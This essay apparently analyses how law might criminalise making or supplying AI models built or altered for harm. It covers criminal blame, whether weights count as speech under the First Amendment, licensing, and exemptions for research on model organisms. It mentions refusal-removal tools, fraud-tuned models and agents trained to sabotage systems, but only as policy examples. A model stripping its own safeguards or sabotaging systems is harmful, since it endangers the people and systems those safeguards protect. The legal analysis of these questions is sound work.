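The argument so far concerns supplying models to others. A model that stays on its maker's computer harms others only if the maker misuses it, someone steals it or it escapes during a test. For most model organisms those risks are small, and the research may prevent more harm than it risks. The claim about added harm is therefore much stronger for supplying a very capable model than for making one.

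### Whether the maker is to blame

When a model harms someone, it is usually because an adult other than its maker decided to commit a crime with it. Under criminal law, that person is mostly to blame, and a supplier is liable only for helping deliberately or knowingly. Lauren Oakden-Rayner made a similar distinction about GPT-4chan. She objected to Kilcher letting anyone use the model, but not to his making and testing it.

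Supporters of an offence can answer that people are also to blame for taking reckless risks. A chemist who leaves a flask of nerve agent on a park bench has done wrong before anyone picks it up, and isn't excused because someone else chose to use it. The comparison fits someone who posts a model that could help start an epidemic, but not someone who posts a small chatbot that will write violent stories and clumsy phishing emails.

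So the hobbyist's blame depends on how bad the likely harm is and how good the reason for posting is. Wanting people to have access to information is a respectable reason, and for most stripped models it is probably good enough. The seller in E has no such defence, because he wants the crimes to happen.

### Gaps in existing crimes

The British government created its image-generator offence because the police could act against abuse images but not against a model built to make them. English law has no such gap for fraud, since prosecutors can already charge the seller in E before anyone has lost money. Under American federal law, prosecutors mostly have to wait for a buyer to commit a crime. That is a reason for Congress to copy the English offence on articles for fraud, which is much narrower than a general offence.

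The better argument for a general offence is that legislators can't list every harm in advance. Someone might train an AI agent to sabotage whatever systems it can reach and release it with no particular victim in mind. The Biological Weapons Convention avoids this problem by restricting biological agents according to their purpose instead of listing prohibited organisms.

A legislature could avoid a word as vague as "harm" by forbidding anyone to make a model with the intention that someone use it to commit a serious crime, or that the model itself do something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Existing criminal law would then determine which acts count.

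Sceptics can still point out that police have apparently arrested nobody for selling a criminal language model, mainly because sellers are hard to find, and a new offence wouldn't make them easier to find. The offence would help when officers seize a computer for another reason and discover a half-finished fraud model on it, but that won't happen often.

### Telling lawful work from unlawful

Germany's Constitutional Court separated security testers from criminals by asking what a program was made for, but some testers remained unsure what they were allowed to do. The problem is worse for models because the weights in A and B are identical, as are those in C and D. An offence defined only by the model would therefore cover both people in each pair or neither. To separate them, the law has to include the maker's intent as part of the offence, and some careful criminals will then escape.

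The wording also has to be clear. American courts strike down a criminal law as too vague if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids or if officials can enforce it as they please. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a federal appeals court decision, Krause (2026) rejected such a challenge to a New Jersey law that forbids giving unlicensed residents digital instructions that "may be used" to program a 3D printer to make a gun. Krause reasoned that whether a file can be used that way is a question of fact, and that the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt addresses hard cases.

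An offence of making a model that "tends to cause harm" would be much more vulnerable to challenge, since it doesn't specify how often, to whom or under what conditions. "A model fine-tuned to write ransomware on request" is closer to the New Jersey wording, because a jury could examine the training data and test the model.

### The cost, and who decides what is harmful

Much of the burden would fall on people who obey the law. An open letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that American leadership in AI depends on an open ecosystem, including models that anyone can inspect, modify and run. Microsoft rents out the computers that run such models, so it isn't neutral, but some clinics and universities do depend on altering weights. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban in name while wanting to outlaw everything that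 makes these models good. A badly drafted offence could have that effect without mentioning open weights, if it made developers afraid to fine-tune them.

The more serious drawback is political. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods work for any purpose, so whoever defines the values decides whether the result is safety or censorship. The training that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a massacre. They report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, and that about half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A government can also widen a rule against "harmful content" later, perhaps in the name of national security.

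Ball and Hackemann's examples extend beyond dictatorships. The Trump administration has pressed American companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's chatbot. Ball and Hackemann don't want alignment research to stop, and accept that some cases are ambiguous because societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins. But they consider alignment clearly misused when it violates recognised human rights or serves a few powerful people at the expense of users.

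Their argument applies especially to a law against removing refusals. They note that people can train away the changes developers make after pre-training, which is bad for safety but also gives users a way around censorship. Someone who removes a Chinese model's refusals so that it will talk about Tiananmen Square may use the same edit as someone who wants malware. If that edit is a crime, whoever decides which requests models must refuse also makes it illegal to modify a model to answer them.

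A supporter of the offence could reply that companies already decide what counts as harm, and that an elected legislature is a better judge of it than a few executives. That is fair, but people can currently undo a company's choice, and the offence would forbid that. A better reply is that banning the making of models for fraud requires no new definition of harm. An offence tied to existing serious crimes gives officials little new power over speech, at least in a country with decent criminal law. Where criticising the government is a serious crime, the same wording would enable censorship. The objection seems decisive against an offence of removing refusals as such, but weak against an offence of making a model for a recognised crime.

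### Whether weights are speech in American law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. If a law restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly drawn to serve a compelling interest. If a law is aimed at something else but also burdens speech, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass. If the law doesn't restrict speech at all, neither test applies.

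People who think publishing weights is speech usually cite two cases about encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but export rules required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express ideas to one another. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that machines run. The full court then withdrew the decision in order to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing.

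In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit went further and held that source code in general is protected, comparing it to a musical score that only musicians can read. But it applied only intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful. So neither case established that the government can't regulate code.

The legal scholar Orin Kerr thought the reasoning in *Junger* would count too many things as speech. Taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, he argued, and kicking someone in the shins conveys the idea of doing so very well, but neither is speech. Krause adopted this criticism in the gun-file case. Her court held that code can be speech, but that purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use isn't covered. Judges have to ask who is communicating with whom through the code, and why. She added that laws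 against distributing viruses or ransomware aren't automatically unconstitutional.

The gun-file publisher asked the Supreme Court in August to review this decision, according to the Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). In September the justices told New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*).

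On this approach, weights look more like object code than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't read meaning in billions of numbers, and that the main use of weights is to instruct a machine. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also conclude that sharing weights is conduct, not speech. By contrast, the policy writer Dean W. Ball, quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants to find test cases to show that creating, distributing and using frontier AI is protected expression.

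Rozenshtein's view seems right for the hobbyist in C, whose users want to run the file. The laboratory in B has a better claim, because audience and purpose matter under Krause's test, and the laboratory publishes its weights alongside a paper so that other specialists can examine what it found. Kerr's padlock is still a problem for the laboratory, because the weights express only information about themselves.

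Even if weights aren't speech, a law about them can restrict speech. The Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' ink and paper in 1983, though neither is speech. Rozenshtein accepts that a restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model. Courts also haven't decided whether a model's outputs are protected. Lyons (2026) reports in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the first court to consider this said it was "not prepared" to call them speech, and the parties then settled. Lyons thinks many outputs are protected, and TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* argues that most current proposals to regulate them would fail strict scrutiny.

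A law that bans a model for the opinions it expresses would be in the most danger, much more than one that bans a model for breaking into computers.

### Incitement, instructions and state of mind

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of revenge at a rally. It held that a state can punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce such action. Posting a model stripped of its safeguards with a note praising anarchy falls far short of that test.

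But a technical manual isn't advocacy. In 1993 a hired killer murdered three people in Maryland after following instructions in the book *Hit Man*. The victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the case go ahead because the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who deliberately helps criminals by giving them detailed instructions. The decision was easier because Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of argument, that it intended to help murderers. The court suggested that merely foreseeing misuse might not be enough for liability. Paladin later settled and stopped selling the book.

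The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *United States v. Hansen* (2023), where it upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or assist a violation. The seller in E is in Paladin's position, except that the evidence of his intent would be his advertisements rather than a concession. The hobbyist in C knows only that a few strangers will probably do something bad. If weights are speech, convicting him on the basis of that knowledge would be hard to defend.

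A Minnesota case may clarify what a law must require before it holds a company liable. In 2026 the state banned technology that lets users make fake nude images of identifiable people. The law imposes strict liability, with fines of up to $500,000 each time a company allows such use (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*). Musk's company xAI sued over the law. Techdirt calls the apps harmful but the law ridiculously overbroad.

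A federal judge refused in September to block Minnesota's nudification ban, finding "without hesitation" that the balance favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. An appeals court then paused the ban, MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports. The appeals court's order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), so it is weak evidence of how the appeal will end. But anyone drafting an offence without a mental element should probably wait for the result.

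### Licences and prior restraint

A licence has its own constitutional difficulty, because American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a government order that blocks publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

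Licensing speech isn't always unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide promptly, go to court to enforce a refusal and carry the burden of proof there. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is sensible, because a deadline and an appeal would add fairly little work for a regulator and would help with the ordinary danger that an official refuses every application.

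A court would probably accept a licensing requirement more readily if the regulator tested what a model can do, such as break into a computer, and disregarded the opinions in the model's output. The regulator would still need evidence, because fear of what a future model might do would be a weak basis for stopping anyone from publishing a current one.

### Four designs compared

Legislators could choose among four designs. An offence of making with harmful purpose applies to anyone who makes a model intending it to be used for a serious crime. A supply offence does not cover making, but forbids knowingly giving, selling or posting a harmfully disposed model to others. A ban on listed traits, such as deception or hacking, forbids making or having a model that shows any of them. A licensing scheme requires permission to develop or publish the most capable models.

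| Test case | Making with harmful purpose | Supply only | Ban on listed traits | Licence for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: faulty model kept in-house | Lawful | Lawful | Illegal if the fault is on the list | Needs permission only if the model is very capable |
| B: the same weights published | Lawful | Illegal without an exemption | Illegal if the fault is on the list, for downloaders too | Needs permission only if the model is very capable |
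| C: stripped model posted free | Lawful unless the hobbyist wants crimes to follow | Illegal | Depends on what the model can do | Mostly falls on the original developer |
| D: stripped model sold to testers | Lawful | Illegal unless the law allows sales to vetted customers | Depends on what the model can do | Mostly falls on the original developer |
| E: model tuned and sold for fraud | Illegal from the start | Illegal once offered or sold | Illegal if the model itself deceives people | Usually outside the scheme |

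The purpose offence matches blame most closely and is the easiest to defend under *Rice*. Its weakness is that it does not apply in C, even if the hobbyist posts a stripped model that can carry out serious computer attacks.

The supply offence deals with C, and the police can enforce it without searching homes. But as defined here it is much too wide, because it treats a romance-story chatbot the same way as GLM-5.3. Legislators could limit it to models above a tested level of dangerous capability and allow supply to customers whom the seller has checked. The firm in D and most hobbyists could then carry on. Somebody would have to run the tests and raise the threshold as ordinary models improve, since there is little point in banning a stripped model that is no more useful to a criminal than unaltered ones.

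Even this narrower offence could stop people from undoing political censorship in the most capable models. Drafters could reduce the problem by covering only the removal of refusals about specified crimes, such as making weapons or breaking into computers. Selective removal is possible, as the search company Perplexity showed in 2025 when it published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Tools like Heretic remove refusals regardless of subject, so hobbyists would have to do more work to comply.

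A ban on traits is the worst of the four for this purpose. It burdens the laboratory in A most, though that laboratory has done nothing wrong and endangers almost nobody, and it depends on measurements of disposition that researchers can't yet make reliably. Its defenders want it mainly for systems so dangerous that nobody's intentions matter. For those systems, a licence serves the same purpose and lets a regulator examine the precautions.

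A licence applies before publication, which matters because developers lose control once weights are public (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). But it barely affects the seller in E, and it can't stop a foreign release. Licensing covers capable models whatever their disposition, and a legislature could reasonably want it without wanting a general offence.

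A purpose offence combined with the narrower supply offence would cover E and the dangerous version of C, but not A. Whether it covered B would depend on the research exemption.

### Choices in a research exemption

Under a pure purpose offence, researchers would hardly need an exemption, since they don't intend anyone to commit a crime, but an express exemption would still reassure university lawyers. Under a supply offence or a ban on traits, much of the research would be illegal without an exemption.

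Legislators first have to decide who qualifies for the exemption. They could limit it to registered institutions, which are easy to check. But papers with one or two authors have supplied much of the evidence on emergent misalignment and abliteration, and this rule might exclude such researchers. It would also favour large AI companies over their critics. Alternatively, legislators could exempt anyone who is really doing research or testing. Criminals would then call themselves researchers, but the law could require a short plan, written before training starts, that states the fault, the reason for creating it and what will happen to the weights. An individual researcher can write such a plan in an afternoon, but someone selling a model for fraud would find it hard to write one consistent with his advertisements.

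Requiring approval in advance means somebody considers the danger before the model exists. Nobody did this before the altered flu viruses were made. But officials or companies may turn away people who embarrass them, and approval takes time. A large laboratory can give its staff other work while it waits, an option that an independent researcher with a three-month grant doesn't have. Approval seems worth the trouble for a very capable model trained to attack or sabotage, but not for a small model trained to flatter. For cases in between, the researcher could notify a regulator and go ahead if it didn't object within, say, 30 days.

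Custody rules should depend on what a thief would gain from the model. A thief would gain a great deal from a saboteur version of Claude but very little from a flattering version of Llama. Requiring a secure facility for every model organism would exclude most independent researchers and protect almost nobody. But anyone who builds a model that attacks other systems should have to keep it off the internet, however small their budget.

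If the exemption covers making but not publication, it protects the laboratory in A but not the one in B. Independent researchers would lose most, since they rely on published organisms that they can't afford to train themselves. Exempting all publication would go too far, because anyone could legally post a dangerous model by attaching a paper. The exemption could instead cover publication unless the model gives a criminal significantly more help than models already available. That would easily cover AuditBench but not something like Hacker-Opus, which outside researchers could study under supervision, preferably through a body independent of the company that made it. The law should also say whether publishing training data or small adapter files counts as publishing the model, since either can be enough to recreate it.

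Last, the law must settle who has to prove whether the work was research. Britain's image-generator offence puts this burden on the defendant. A company can pay lawyers to meet it, but an independent researcher may give up the project rather than risk a trial. If the burden fell entirely on prosecutors, they would have to disprove research in every case, even when nobody had suggested it. English law often uses a rule between these two, in which the defendant only has to produce some evidence and the prosecutor must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt. A research plan written before training began would usually be enough evidence.
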